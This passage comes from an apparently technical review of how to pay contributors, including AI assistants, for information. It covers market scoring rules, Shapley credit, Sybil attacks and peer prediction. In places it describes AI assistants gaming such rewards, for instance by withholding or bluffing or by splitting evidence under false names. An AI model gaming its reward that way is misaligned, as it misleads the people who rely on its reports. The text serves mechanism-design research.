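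Both rewards depend only on the judge's later opinion, which can be much less accurate than the models' information would allow. Suppose 70 of 100 hidden coins show heads. The judge has time to look at ten, sees seven heads, counts each unseen coin as half a head, and estimates 52. The predictor has access to all the coins, but its reward is highest if it predicts about 52. Letting the judge rely on the predictor's answers to smaller questions, such as the number of heads in each half, could get around the time limit. This works if the questions keep getting smaller until the judge can check one, but two wrong answers could also make each other look right. Hubinger also accepts that some wrong argument might remain more convincing than any right one, even after the judge has heard every reply.

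Three of the four proposals don't need a checkable answer, so they can be used on a much wider range of questions. But they can reward persuasion when the judge reflects and still doesn't correct a mistake.

### Why the order matters

The value of a contribution can depend on what comes after it, but a market scoring rule pays only for the immediate change it makes. Ought points out, for example, that a deletion can look like vandalism until its author adds the replacement text.

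Two examples in *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) show the extremes. In one, both contributors already know the answer to a question that starts at 50%. In the other, each has privately seen a random bit (0 or 1), and the answer is yes if the bits differ and no if they match (their XOR). Either bit alone leaves the probability at 50%, but together they settle the question. The table shows average payments in bits, where one bit is the value of settling an even yes-or-no question (0.693 in the natural-logarithm units used so far). The middle row adds a less extreme case, in which two tests make independent errors.

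| What the contributors know | First speaker earns | Second speaker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Each has a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| Each has one bit of an XOR | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the two contributors hold equally useful information, but their pay depends on who speaks first. The Shapley value would remove this dependence on order by averaging each contributor's pay over both orders.

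A contributor who can choose when to speak can also exploit the order. Suppose Alice has a turn before Bob and another after him. If Bob reveals what he knows, she can choose between her turns by comparing the two columns. She should speak early when both know the answer, and also in the tests case. With the XOR, she should withhold her bit until Bob has announced his, and then collect the whole payment. Bob earns nothing for stating his bit, but he loses nothing either.

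Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less the more one already knows, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone but rain is likely when the two are close. Using a strict version of each definition, Chen and Waggoner prove that traders with substitutes reveal everything as early as they can in every equilibrium, and traders with complements withhold everything as long as possible. If the information doesn't meet the strict definition of substitutes, then for some order of trading, no equilibrium of the usual refined kind has every trader revealing everything as early as possible.

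Kong and Schoenebeck derive the two-contributor result more directly from the link between payments and mutual information. They compare how much Alice's evidence reveals about the answer on its own with how much it adds once Bob's is known. The first amount is at least as large as the second if their evidence is independent once the answer is fixed, as with two tests whose errors are unrelated. The second is at least as large as the first if their evidence is independent before anyone knows the answer, as with the two random bits.

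Alice could also lie, which is worse than waiting. Suppose she announces the wrong bit and Bob believes her. He works out the wrong answer, moves the probability of the right one from 50% to 1%, and loses 5.6 bits. Alice then corrects it to 99% and gains 6.6 bits. If she had waited for Bob to announce his bit instead, she could have gained at most 1 bit. If Bob expects her to lie, he will ignore her, and her first turn becomes useless.

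The usual guarantee of honesty fails here because it covers only traders who ignore how a report affects their later profits, as Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues note in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2009). *The Structure of Signals* reports that in Chen and colleagues' model, honest reporting remains an equilibrium when the traders' evidence is independent given the answer, but not when it is unconditionally independent. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that traders can hide evidence but cannot misreport it. They cite earlier work in a restricted setting where traders could mislead each other but did not do so in equilibrium.

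Most real evidence probably mixes the two types. A bug report might confirm what another reviewer has found and also supply half of a new diagnosis, so its author would want to publish one part immediately and save the other. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result of theirs in which even a single bit is of both types. There is little theory for such cases. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that merely giving Bob a second turn, after Alice's, could require new methods.

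A better scoring rule may not solve the problem. Chen and Waggoner asked whether one can always design a decision problem, and so a scoring rule, that turns given pieces of information into substitutes, and their answer is largely negative. Developers of AI assistants have a simpler option than market operators, because they control who speaks and when. They can give each assistant one turn and no share in later payments, so that it has nothing to gain by waiting or bluffing. But if two assistants each hold one input to an XOR, the first to speak still earns nothing for revealing its input, so training would give it no reason to do so.

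### What a bare probability leaves out

If Alice and Bob may state only probabilities in the XOR example, each says 50%, and they agree without having learned anything. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. They prove that it cannot happen when the contributors' evidence is independent given the answer. In that case, if ten contributors each have at most 0.01 bits left to add, together they have at most 0.1 bits. In the XOR example, neither person has anything to add alone, but together they have a full bit. Chen and Waggoner rule out this problem by assuming that different evidence always leads to different probabilities, which is not true of the XOR bits.

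Overlapping sources cause a more ordinary kind of loss. Suppose the probability that a program works starts at 50%, and two reviewers who have not spoken to each other both put it at 80%. If they ran the same test, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If they ran independent tests, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. The reviewers report the same numbers in both cases, so even a perfect reasoner who sees only those reports cannot tell whether the answer should be 80% or 94%.

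Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, work out how much this costs. In their model, every expert's evidence consists of small pieces, some of which other experts also have. An explanation identifies the pieces, so later experts can discount the ones they have already counted. Without explanations, they know only the typical overlap between two experts, ρ, and have to discount everyone's evidence by the same factor. For t experts, the evidence then adds up to the equivalent of

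t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

experts with no overlap. If the overlap is one half, three experts are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of experts can ever be worth more than 2. With explanations, three are worth 1.75 if new information dries up as fast as the model allows. The ceiling in that case is still 2, so explanations only get the group there sooner. If new information dries up more slowly, the ceiling rises as well, to about 2.7 at the middle setting of the relevant parameter. Explanations add nothing if the experts share no evidence or have exactly the same evidence.

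### Paying for explanations

Explanations take effort, and an ordinary market scoring rule gives experts no reason to write them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore put a supervisor, who acts as the judge, between the experts and the sponsor. Each expert reads everything reported so far, then sends the supervisor a probability and, if they choose, an explanation. The supervisor then updates their belief and states it. When the answer is known, the sponsor pays the supervisor for the accuracy of every stated belief and pays each expert for their accuracy gain, which is the improvement in the supervisor's logarithmic score.

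This alone does not lead experts to explain their reports. A supervisor who trusts an expert will adopt the expert's probability with or without reasons, so the expert has no reason to write them. Everyone is worse off later, because the next expert cannot see which evidence has already been counted. The supervisor can fix this by committing in advance to ignore any report without an explanation, so that an expert who omits one earns nothing.

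The sponsor must also pay enough to make the effort worthwhile. If an explanation costs $2 of effort and the expected improvement is 0.05, β must exceed $40. Under these conditions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that reporting honest probabilities with honest explanations is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour and everyone updates by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

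The guarantee is weaker for the explanation than for the probability. An expert strictly loses by misstating the probability, but any explanation that supports the same probability earns the same money, even an invented one. The same is true with a single assistant. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest adding a share of the supervisor's future score to the expert's payment, since a false explanation will mislead later experts about what the group already knows.

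The proof assumes that all participants start from the same prior probability and trust that the others are truthful, that each expert reports once, and that the supervisor can credibly promise to throw away useful reports. It also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, which excludes XOR-like cases, where an explanation would matter most. In those cases, the first expert's bit would not improve the supervisor's score, so no value of β could make explaining it worthwhile. A share of future scores might help here too, because the first expert would profit when the second completed the answer.

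Srinivasan and colleagues see language models as natural supervisors, because the job is to read explanations and update a forecast, and a model would not need payment. They leave experiments to future work. They also sketch a version for questions without a checkable answer. It borrows from self-resolving markets and uses the supervisor's final belief in place of the truth.

### Paying for evidence

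Hossain and colleagues pay for evidence separately from belief. Their evidence market is a logarithmic market scoring rule in which β falls as the quality of the evidence on record rises. A trader can submit a probability, some evidence or both. If the new evidence lowers β from β₀ to β₁ and the trader moves the market from p to their true belief q, the expected payment is

β₀ KL(q‖p) + (β₀ − β₁) H(q),

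where H is entropy. The first term is the usual reward for improving the forecast, and the second is a reward for the evidence.

Suppose good evidence lowers β from $100 to $80 in a market at 50%. A trader who submits it and leaves the probability alone earns $13.86 whichever way the question resolves. In a market at 90%, a trader who agrees with the price earns $6.50 on average for the same evidence, because less uncertainty remains. A trader who submits evidence without taking a position never loses money, which should attract cautious contributors. The sponsor's total loss still cannot exceed the starting β times ln n.

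If an outside event settles the question, each trader does best by stating their true belief and submitting all their evidence. This holds whatever the others do, so it is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. The proof covers only one visit to the market at a time, so it doesn't rule out the waiting and bluffing described above.

The market can also settle a question using the evidence it has collected. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, the question is which language model is best at some task, and the evidence is a set of test questions. Once K test questions have accumulated, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits how much a trader can influence the result by hiding inconvenient questions. A trader who holds m of the K questions and withholds some of them can shift the chances of the outcomes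 by at most m/(τK) in total. The sponsor chooses τ, and a higher value makes the draw more random.

That protection makes the result less informative. With τ at 1, a trader who holds 10 of 1,000 questions can shift the chances by no more than 0.01. But at the same setting, if one model answers 70% of the questions correctly and its only rival 30%, the better model wins the draw only about 60% of the time, so traders are betting largely on chance. Hossain and colleagues answer that the sponsor can ignore the draw and look at the collected evidence, which is valuable in its own right.

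All of this depends on measuring the quality of evidence correctly. The proofs assume that traders might withhold evidence but never fabricate it, and that they already have it at no cost. To catch irrelevant, false or duplicate submissions, Hossain and colleagues propose a language model as gatekeeper. When a market settles itself, traders who think the gatekeeper made a mistake can stake money on a challenge, which they lose if the gatekeeper upholds its decision. Asking other traders to vouch for evidence would not work well, because they have their own positions to protect.

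For questions that an outside event will settle, the proposal measures a submission's quality by how far it moves the gatekeeper's probability. A false or repeated claim should not move a competent gatekeeper. But the measure counts movement in either direction, so if one submission raises the probability and the next lowers it again, both earn credit. It also gives no credit for the first bit of an XOR, because that bit alone does not change the probability. And a fabricated statistic that fools the gatekeeper earns an evidence payment even if the outcome later proves it wrong, because this part of the reward depends on the gatekeeper's opinion, not on the truth.

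## The theory of dividing credit by the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages each contributor's payment over all the orders in which the contributors could have spoken, so it does not depend on who speaks first. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. To apply it here, let v(C) be the accuracy gain of a judge who has seen only the contributions in the set C. With n contributors, contributor i receives

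φᵢ = Σ w(C) × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], where w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every set C of the other contributions, and |C| is the number of contributions in C. The difference in square brackets is what i adds for a judge who has already seen C. The weight w(C) is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

In the code-review example, the failing input and the proof that the problem allows inputs of that length produce a Brier gain of 0.35, but only when presented together. The assistant that comes second therefore adds the whole 0.35. Each assistant comes second in half of the orders, so each earns 0.175.

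The next table does the same for the pairs of contributors discussed under payment in sequence, again in bits. The last column shows each contributor's leave-one-out credit, which is the accuracy the judge would lose if only that contribution were missing.

| What the contributors know | In sequence (first, second) | Shapley (each) | Leave-one-out (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
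| Each has a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.278, 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| Each has one bit of an XOR | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top and bottom rows, assigning credit in sequence gives all of it to one contributor, while the Shapley value gives each contributor half. Under the Shapley value, an assistant that knows one input to an XOR therefore earns some credit for revealing it, whichever turn it gets.

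### The axioms, and whether honesty pays

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency requires the credit to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry requires equal credit for two contributors who would add the same amount to every set of the other contributors. The null-player axiom requires that a contributor who adds nothing to any set gets no credit. Additivity requires a contributor's credit for two questions together to equal the sum of their credit for each.

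These are conditions of fairness, and none of them requires honest reports. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, adds an incentive for honesty by applying the Shapley value to a proper score of the group's forecast. In any one order of contributors, each is paid as under a market scoring rule with a single turn, so an honest report gives the best expected payment. An honest report therefore also gives the best expected payment when payments are averaged over all orders, as the Shapley value requires. The proof assumes that the other contributors are honest and that someone correctly turns the combined evidence into a probability.

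It also assumes that contributors do not know each other's evidence. A contributor who does would generally want to report it as well. If Ann has evidence that settles the question and Bob has none, Ann should earn all the credit, but Bob can take half of it by repeating her evidence.

Conitzer gives another example of why scoring each contributor separately is a poor alternative. Two people hold the same evidence and a third holds different evidence. Either piece alone raises the probability of an event to 70%, and both together raise it to 90%. Scored separately, all three earn the same amount. If the probability starts at 50% and the event happens, the Shapley value under the logarithmic score gives 0.280 to the third person and 0.154 to each of the others.

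The Shapley value can be negative for a contributor who misleads the judge. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) uses the Shapley value to train a group of small language models that search a collection of documents for contradictions. In an illustrative run, rewarding each member for its own success gives two members full credit for the same finding. Rewarding every member for the team's result gives a member that made only wrong claims as much credit as the rest. The Shapley value splits credit for the shared finding and subtracts credit for each wrong claim from the member that made it, and the members' credits still add up to the team's result.

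### Measuring what each subset does

With n contributions there are 2ⁿ subsets, or 1,024 for ten contributions and more than a million for twenty. Each subset needs a judge who has seen only the contributions in it, so a person who has read a contribution cannot judge any subset that omits it.

Developers could recruit fresh judges for every subset. Assigning people at random makes the estimates unbiased, but they are still noisy because people differ. Suppose that an argument improves the Brier score by 0.05 on average and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Measuring that improvement with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,250 judges who have seen the argument and 1,250 who have not. With ten contributors, this is one of the 512 comparisons needed to calculate each contributor's value.

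Sampling orders takes much less work. A judge reads all the contributions in a random order and states a belief after each one, which gives one measurement for every contributor. The average over many judges is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value if a judge's belief depends on what they have read and not on the order. If judges give more weight to what they read first, the average still treats contributors alike, but it no longer measures what each subset of contributions would do on its own.

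Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, a design for a market in training data, work out how many orders are enough. With M contributors and a score between 0 and 1, more than

M ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders bring every share within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ. For ten contributors, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,845 orders. The guarantee does not cover the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. An assistant in training may need far fewer orders per question, because unbiased noise averages out over many questions. A bias would remain.

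A language model can replace the human judge, since developers can restart it for each subset with no memory of the others. This avoids the problem that people can't unread what they have seen, but it adds a bias wherever the model and people find different things convincing. In their deepfake study, Guo and colleagues avoided retesting people by using past data to estimate the information value of every combination of seven video features, such as blurriness. They then took the Shapley value of each feature. As they acknowledge, this measures only what an ideal user could gain. It also misses any feature that becomes useful only in combination with something the researchers did not record.

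Calculating exact Shapley values takes one run per subset, even with a simulated judge. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reduces the number of runs by grouping documents with similar content, on the assumption that they deserve similar credit. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, but four groups of documents have only 16. The estimate is biased if the decisive fact lies in a small difference in wording between documents in the same group.

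When a language model combines the agents' answers, *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) drops the Shapley calculation and asks another model to read the conversation and estimate each agent's contribution. The agents never see these estimates, which makes gaming harder. Ought suggests a similar shortcut with people, asking the person paying how much worse off they would have been without a given contribution. Both shortcuts are easy to apply, but they bring back the weakness of an approval reward, because a judge who still believes a false argument will report that it helped.

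Leave-one-out credit needs only n + 1 conditions, one with all n contributions and n that each omit a different one. Its main advantage is a stronger guarantee of honesty. Conitzer proves that if the others are honest, a contributor does best by being honest too, even knowing everyone else's evidence. For example, Bob would get no credit for repeating Ann's finding.

But Ann would also get no credit, because the judge now needs only one of the two copies. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for this reason. The method also credits each holder of an XOR bit with a full bit, so the total credit is twice what the judge gained. It gives too little credit to evidence that overlaps and too much to evidence that is more useful in combination, and more measurements will not correct either error.

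### Copies and false names

Agarwal and colleagues also describe how a contributor can raise its Shapley value by submitting the same evidence under several names. Suppose two contributors hold the same evidence, which is worth 1. In any order, only the first contributor adds anything, so each gets 1/2. Then one of them submits the evidence again under a second name. Each of the three names now comes first in a third of the orders, so the attacker gets 2/3, although the judge has learned nothing new. With k names the attacker gets k/(k + 1), so an attacker with nine names would get 90% of the credit.

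Contributors can use a different trick when evidence is useful only in combination. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two contributors whose evidence is worth nothing apart and 1 together. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. If one contributor splits their evidence between two names, so that the judge needs all three pieces, each piece earns 1/3 and that contributor again collects 2/3. An assistant could do this by sending half of a failing input under one name and half under another.

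*Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig, 2023) gives a similar case from cryptocurrency trading. A profitable trade must pass through three exchange pools, and each pool's owner earns a third of the profit. If one owner replaces their pool with two, linked by a newly invented token, that owner earns half.

Computer scientists call the use of fake identities a Sybil attack. Mazorra Roig proves that the Shapley value is not Sybil-proof. Since no other rule satisfies the four axioms, no rule can satisfy all four and be Sybil-proof. In the duplication example, symmetry and efficiency are enough to cause the problem. Symmetry requires equal pay for the three identical names, and efficiency requires the payments to add up to 1, so each name must receive 1/3. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that when sellers are anonymous, payments cannot both add up to the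 whole gain and be safe against copying.

One of these two axioms therefore has to be dropped, and payment in sequence drops symmetry. A second copy adds nothing for a judge who has seen the first, so it earns nothing, and a contributor who splits a message into consecutive parts earns the same total as for the whole message. But payments then depend on the order of contributions, which the Shapley value was supposed to prevent.

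Developers who run the assistants themselves have an easier option. They know which assistant sent each message, so they can treat everything from one assistant as a single contribution. This does not help on a platform open to outsiders, and it does not fix honest redundancy. If three copies of one model and a single copy of another all find the same bug, the three copies together receive 3/4 of the credit.

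### Paying less for copies

Most defences keep symmetry and give up efficiency. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study cases where each contribution is worth less the more the group already has. They call a rule replication-robust if a contributor's copies together never earn more than the original would have earned without being copied, a condition the Shapley value does not meet.

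The Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, does better. It averages what a contributor adds over all subsets of the others, giving each subset equal weight. In the duplication example, a name adds something to only one of the four subsets of the other two names, the empty set, so each name earns 1/4. The attacker's two names together earn 1/2, the same as before the attack. A third name would lower the attacker's total to 3/8.

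The attack still cuts the rival's pay from 1/2 to 1/4, and a quarter of the gain is left unpaid. If the sponsor scales the payments back up to a total of 1, the attacker gets 2/3 again. In other cases, the Banzhaf payments exceed the gain. In Mazorra Roig's example with three contributors, the payments total 5.5 and the gain is 5, so the sponsor has to cover the difference.

Mazorra Roig proves that a symmetric, Sybil-proof rule designed without knowing how many contributors to expect can guarantee distributing no more than n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the gain. The limit comes from cases where the evidence is useless until every piece is in place. In such cases, five contributors would share at most 31% of the gain and ten at most 2%. This leaves little reward for evidence that rewarding contributors in sequence already handles badly.

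Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but multiply each share by a penalty,

exp(−λ × total similarity to the other contributions),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, two contributors with identical evidence earn 0.184 each instead of 0.5. If one of them posts a copy, that contributor's total falls to 0.090, so copying no longer pays. But even without an attack, the two honest contributors receive only 37% of the gain between them. The copy also cuts the rival's pay to 0.045, so someone who wanted to drive a competitor away could still use it.

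Charging for identities is another possibility. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, consider a reward of 10 that is shared equally among all names. Each name costs 0.1 to create, and the other participants use three names in total. After that cost, a participant makes 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two. Profit peaks at about 6.8 with 14 names. Each name would have to cost at least 1.5 to deter a participant from creating a second, which is more than half of the 2.5 that an honest participant receives. The paper instead proposes shrinking the total reward as more names appear, which again gives up efficiency.

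### Grouping before sharing

Burnat and Davidson's "quotient semivalues" treat a group of linked submissions as one contributor. A semivalue is any weighted average of what a contributor adds to sets of the others; the Shapley and Banzhaf values are examples. The method links submissions that look like the same item, using file fingerprints, similarity of content or records of origin, and groups everything connected by these links. Each group enters the calculation through a standard representative, so ten copies count once. The method then computes the semivalue over groups and divides each group's credit among the names in it.

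In the duplication example, grouping puts the attacker's two names and the rival's one name together. If the three names share the group's credit equally, the attacker still collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that false names gain nothing if the attack leaves the groups and their representatives unchanged and the division inside each group preserves every owner's share. The second condition requires some knowledge of who owns which account, because submissions alone cannot show whether two identical accounts belong to one person or two.

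They tested the method on data for training a simple classifier, with eight providers who each supplied 60 examples. The table shows the attacker's total pay divided by what they would have earned honestly, so a figure above 1 means the attack was profitable.

| Attack | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out | Shapley, grouped by similarity | Shapley, grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
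| Exact copies under a second name | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under a second name | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three names, no overlap | 1.60 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping by similarity removed the profit from copying but did nothing against splitting, because the pieces do not resemble each other. Only knowing the true owners stopped that attack. The Banzhaf value made all three attacks unprofitable without any grouping, but the shares it assigns do not add up to the gain. The leave-one-out figures have standard errors of around 0.4, so they mainly show how unstable that method is.

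Grouping can also increase the attacker's gain from splitting. When Burnat and Davidson loosened the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.85, the gain rose to 1.84, above the 1.60 that the attacker would have made with no defence. The looser threshold merged independent providers, and the attacker's extra names then took a larger share of the merged group's credit.

Another test added errors to a correct grouping during a near-copy attack that gained 1.71 under the plain Shapley value. Compared with the correct grouping, wrongly linking 40% of unrelated pairs raised the gain to 2.46, while missing 40% of the true links raised it only to 1.13. When 20% of unrelated pairs were wrongly linked, splitting a group's credit according to how many distinct items each name owned, instead of equally among names, reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

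The right threshold depends on the material. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 stopped the near-copy attack, but at 0.95 and above the attack produced a gain of 1.78, slightly more than with no defence. On one set of images, the attack gained nothing under the plain Shapley value, but grouping at a threshold of 0.65 or below doubled what the attacker received. Burnat and Davidson's method for estimating a safe range in advance worked on these images, which they had not used to develop it.

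All of these results concern training data, and the near-copies were made by adding a little random noise to the originals' numerical representations. An AI assistant that rewords an argument could move it much further from the original. The experiments also did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

Two reviewers who run independent tests and get the same result may write almost identical arguments. Grouping arguments by wording would treat the second as a copy and give no credit for the evidence its test adds.

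## The theory of peer prediction, for questions without a checkable answer

Some questions will never have a true answer to score against, such as whether a research plan that nobody carries out was promising. Peer prediction instead scores each report using other contributors' reports on the same question.

### Predicting another reviewer's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave the method its name. To see how it works, suppose that half of all research plans are promising. Two reviewers read the same plan separately, and each comes away with a "high" or a "low" impression. An impression is right 80% of the time, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A reviewer with a high impression therefore thinks the plan is 80% likely to be promising, and the chance that the other reviewer also has a high impression is

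0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

After a low impression, that chance is 0.32.

Each reviewer reports only "high" or "low". The designer of the scheme turns the report into a prediction about the other reviewer (68% "high" or 32% "high") and grades that prediction with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, reviewer i earns

ln P(rⱼ | rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the reviewer's own report and rⱼ is what the other reviewer reported. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a high impression expects

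- 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 = −0.63 for reporting "high", and
- 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 = −0.90 for reporting "low".

Honesty does better because it makes the designer's prediction match the reviewer's own belief. The same argument works whenever different impressions lead to different predictions about the other reviewer.

In this example, paying reviewers for agreeing would also work, since a reviewer with a high impression expects the other to share it. Miller and colleagues give a case where it would not. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%, and the two kinds are equally common. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks the next buyer is 54% likely to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead this buyer to claim satisfaction. Under peer prediction, that claim would be scored as a prediction of 71%, which is too high. The buyer expects a score of −0.75 for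 the false claim and −0.69 for the truth.

Reviewers also need a reason to read the plan. In the 80% example, a reviewer who guesses without reading expects a score of −0.76, so reading raises the expected score by about 0.136 points. If reading takes $10 worth of effort, the designer must pay at least $74 per point. Adding a constant to every payment makes them all positive without changing anyone's incentives. A larger payment per point can also outweigh a reviewer's outside interest in the verdict, if the designer knows roughly how large that interest is.

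With an ordinary proper scoring rule, honesty is the best policy whatever other people do, but here it is best only if the other reviewer is honest. Two reviewers who always say "high" would each score −0.39, which is more than honest reviewers would score. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such methods, recommends scoring reports against the truth whenever it is available.

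The designer also has to know how common promising plans are and how reliable the reviewers are. Suppose the reviewers know that only one plan in ten is promising, but the designer assumes half are. A reviewer with a high impression now expects the other to say "high" with a probability of 38%. This is much closer to the 32% that the designer predicts after a "low" report, so the reviewer expects a better score for lying (−0.68) than for honesty (−0.85). Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings, or asking reviewers for their background beliefs before they see the item. Later designs try to avoid the problem.

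### Designs that need less prior knowledge

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, gets the missing knowledge from the contributors. Each gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Let x̄ₖ be the share who actually answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. A contributor who answers k and predicts the shares y earns

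ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σₘ x̄ₘ ln(yₘ / x̄ₘ).

The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second term, weighted by a positive α, rewards accurate predictions and is zero when a prediction is perfect.

Honest answers have higher expected scores because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Suppose a large crowd of reviewers reads a promising plan. Then 80% say "high". Reviewers with high impressions predicted that 68% would say this, and the rest predicted 32%, so the geometric mean of all the predictions is 58%. "High" is therefore more common than predicted and scores 0.31, while "low" scores −0.62. A reviewer with a high impression can't be sure that the plan is promising, but expects to score 0.13 by saying "high" and −0.43 by saying "low".

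The designer no longer needs to know any probabilities, but contributors must still share the same background beliefs, and the original proof requires a large crowd. The formula is also hard to explain. Lehmann considers this a general weakness of the field, because a payment rule cannot motivate people who don't understand how their reports affect their pay.

Multi-task mechanisms avoid the second question by asking the same contributors about many similar items. The designer can then see how often two people agree by chance. In correlated agreement, a 2016 design by Shnayder and colleagues, the payment to contributor i for question 1 is

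S(rᵢ₁, rⱼ₁) − S(rᵢ₂, rⱼ₃).

Here rᵢ₂ is i's report on question 2 and rⱼ₃ is j's report on question 3. S(a, b) is 1 if the answers a and b occur together on the same question more often than by chance, and 0 otherwise. With two options, a score of 1 usually means that the answers match, but on a longer scale "good" and "excellent" might also score 1.

Two honest reviewers in the 80% example match on the same plan 68% of the time and on different plans 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. A reviewer who says "high" about everything matches equally often in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) interprets payments of this kind as mutual information. In its example, a buyer pays each hospital for how much its labels of medical images reveal about another hospital's labels.

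To use correlated agreement, the designer needs to know only which answers tend to go together, and can estimate this from enough reports. But the questions must be alike, and contributors must treat them all the same way. In an earlier multi-task design by Dasgupta and Ghosh, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that a dishonest equilibrium pays the same.

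Determinant mutual information, proposed by Yuqing Kong in 2020, does not even require that list. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, set out the version for yes-or-no reports. The designer splits the questions into two halves. For each half, a 2 × 2 table M counts how often the two contributors gave each pair of answers. The payment is

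det(M₁) × det(M₂), where det(M) = M(yes, yes) M(no, no) − M(yes, no) M(no, yes).

A reviewer who always gives the same answer fills only one row of the table, which makes the determinant zero. The determinant is also zero when a half contains only one question, so the method needs at least four questions, two in each half. With four questions, honest reviewers in the 80% example score 0.18² = 0.032 on average. A reviewer who reverses a random quarter of their reports halves both expected determinants, which cuts their average score to a quarter of that.

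A contributor who treats all the questions alike can't do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. This guarantee is much stronger than an equilibrium. But if a reviewer reverses every report, both determinants change sign, so their product stays the same. We can therefore tell from the payment that the reports contain information, but not which label means "promising".

A design by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu works with a single question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it to language models. One participant is the source, another is the target, and an expert tries to predict the target's answer Aₜ before and after seeing the source's answer Aₛ. The scores are

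- source: ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ), and
- expert: ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) + ln P(Aₜ).

The source's score is the logarithmic accuracy gain, calculated with the target's answer in place of the truth. The expert gets a proper score for both predictions and so has a reason to state them honestly. Participants take turns as source and target. They receive no score as targets, but they still have a reason to answer well because they do not know which role they have. The designer needs no probabilities because the expert supplies them. A language model can do this even for free-text answers.

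If everyone shares the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium rewards the participants more on average. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for people whose beliefs differ, as long as the pools of participants and experts are large and both come from the same population. For example, suppose that one answer can shift the log probability of another by at most 1, and that any two people's log probabilities for an answer differ by at most 1. With four possible answers, the theorem requires 1,474 participants and 1,474 experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by being dishonest. The proof doesn't cover smaller pools, though they may work in practice.

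The table shows a reviewer's average score under each design in the 80% example when everyone else is honest. The scales differ between rows, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Design | Honest | Always "high" | Always reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | −0.63 | −0.76 | −0.90 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum, answer term only | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
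| Determinant mutual information, four questions | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Source, target and expert | 0.066 | −0.069 | −0.21 |

No peer prediction mechanism is best for every purpose. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that one mechanism may offer a stronger guarantee than another, but only under a stronger assumption.

### Letting a later participant stand in for the truth

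The reports so far have been simple answers, but a judge often wants a probability. One option is to score each person's probability against the average of everyone's. Lehmann describes several versions, including reciprocal scoring, which scores one group's forecasts against the median forecast of another. These methods work best when contributors believe the combined forecast is better than their own.

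Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) makes two objections to scoring people's answers against one another's. Everyone might settle on an arbitrary round number. More seriously, someone who finds a clever new argument about the risk of nuclear war, and doubts that others will think of it, will score better by ignoring it.

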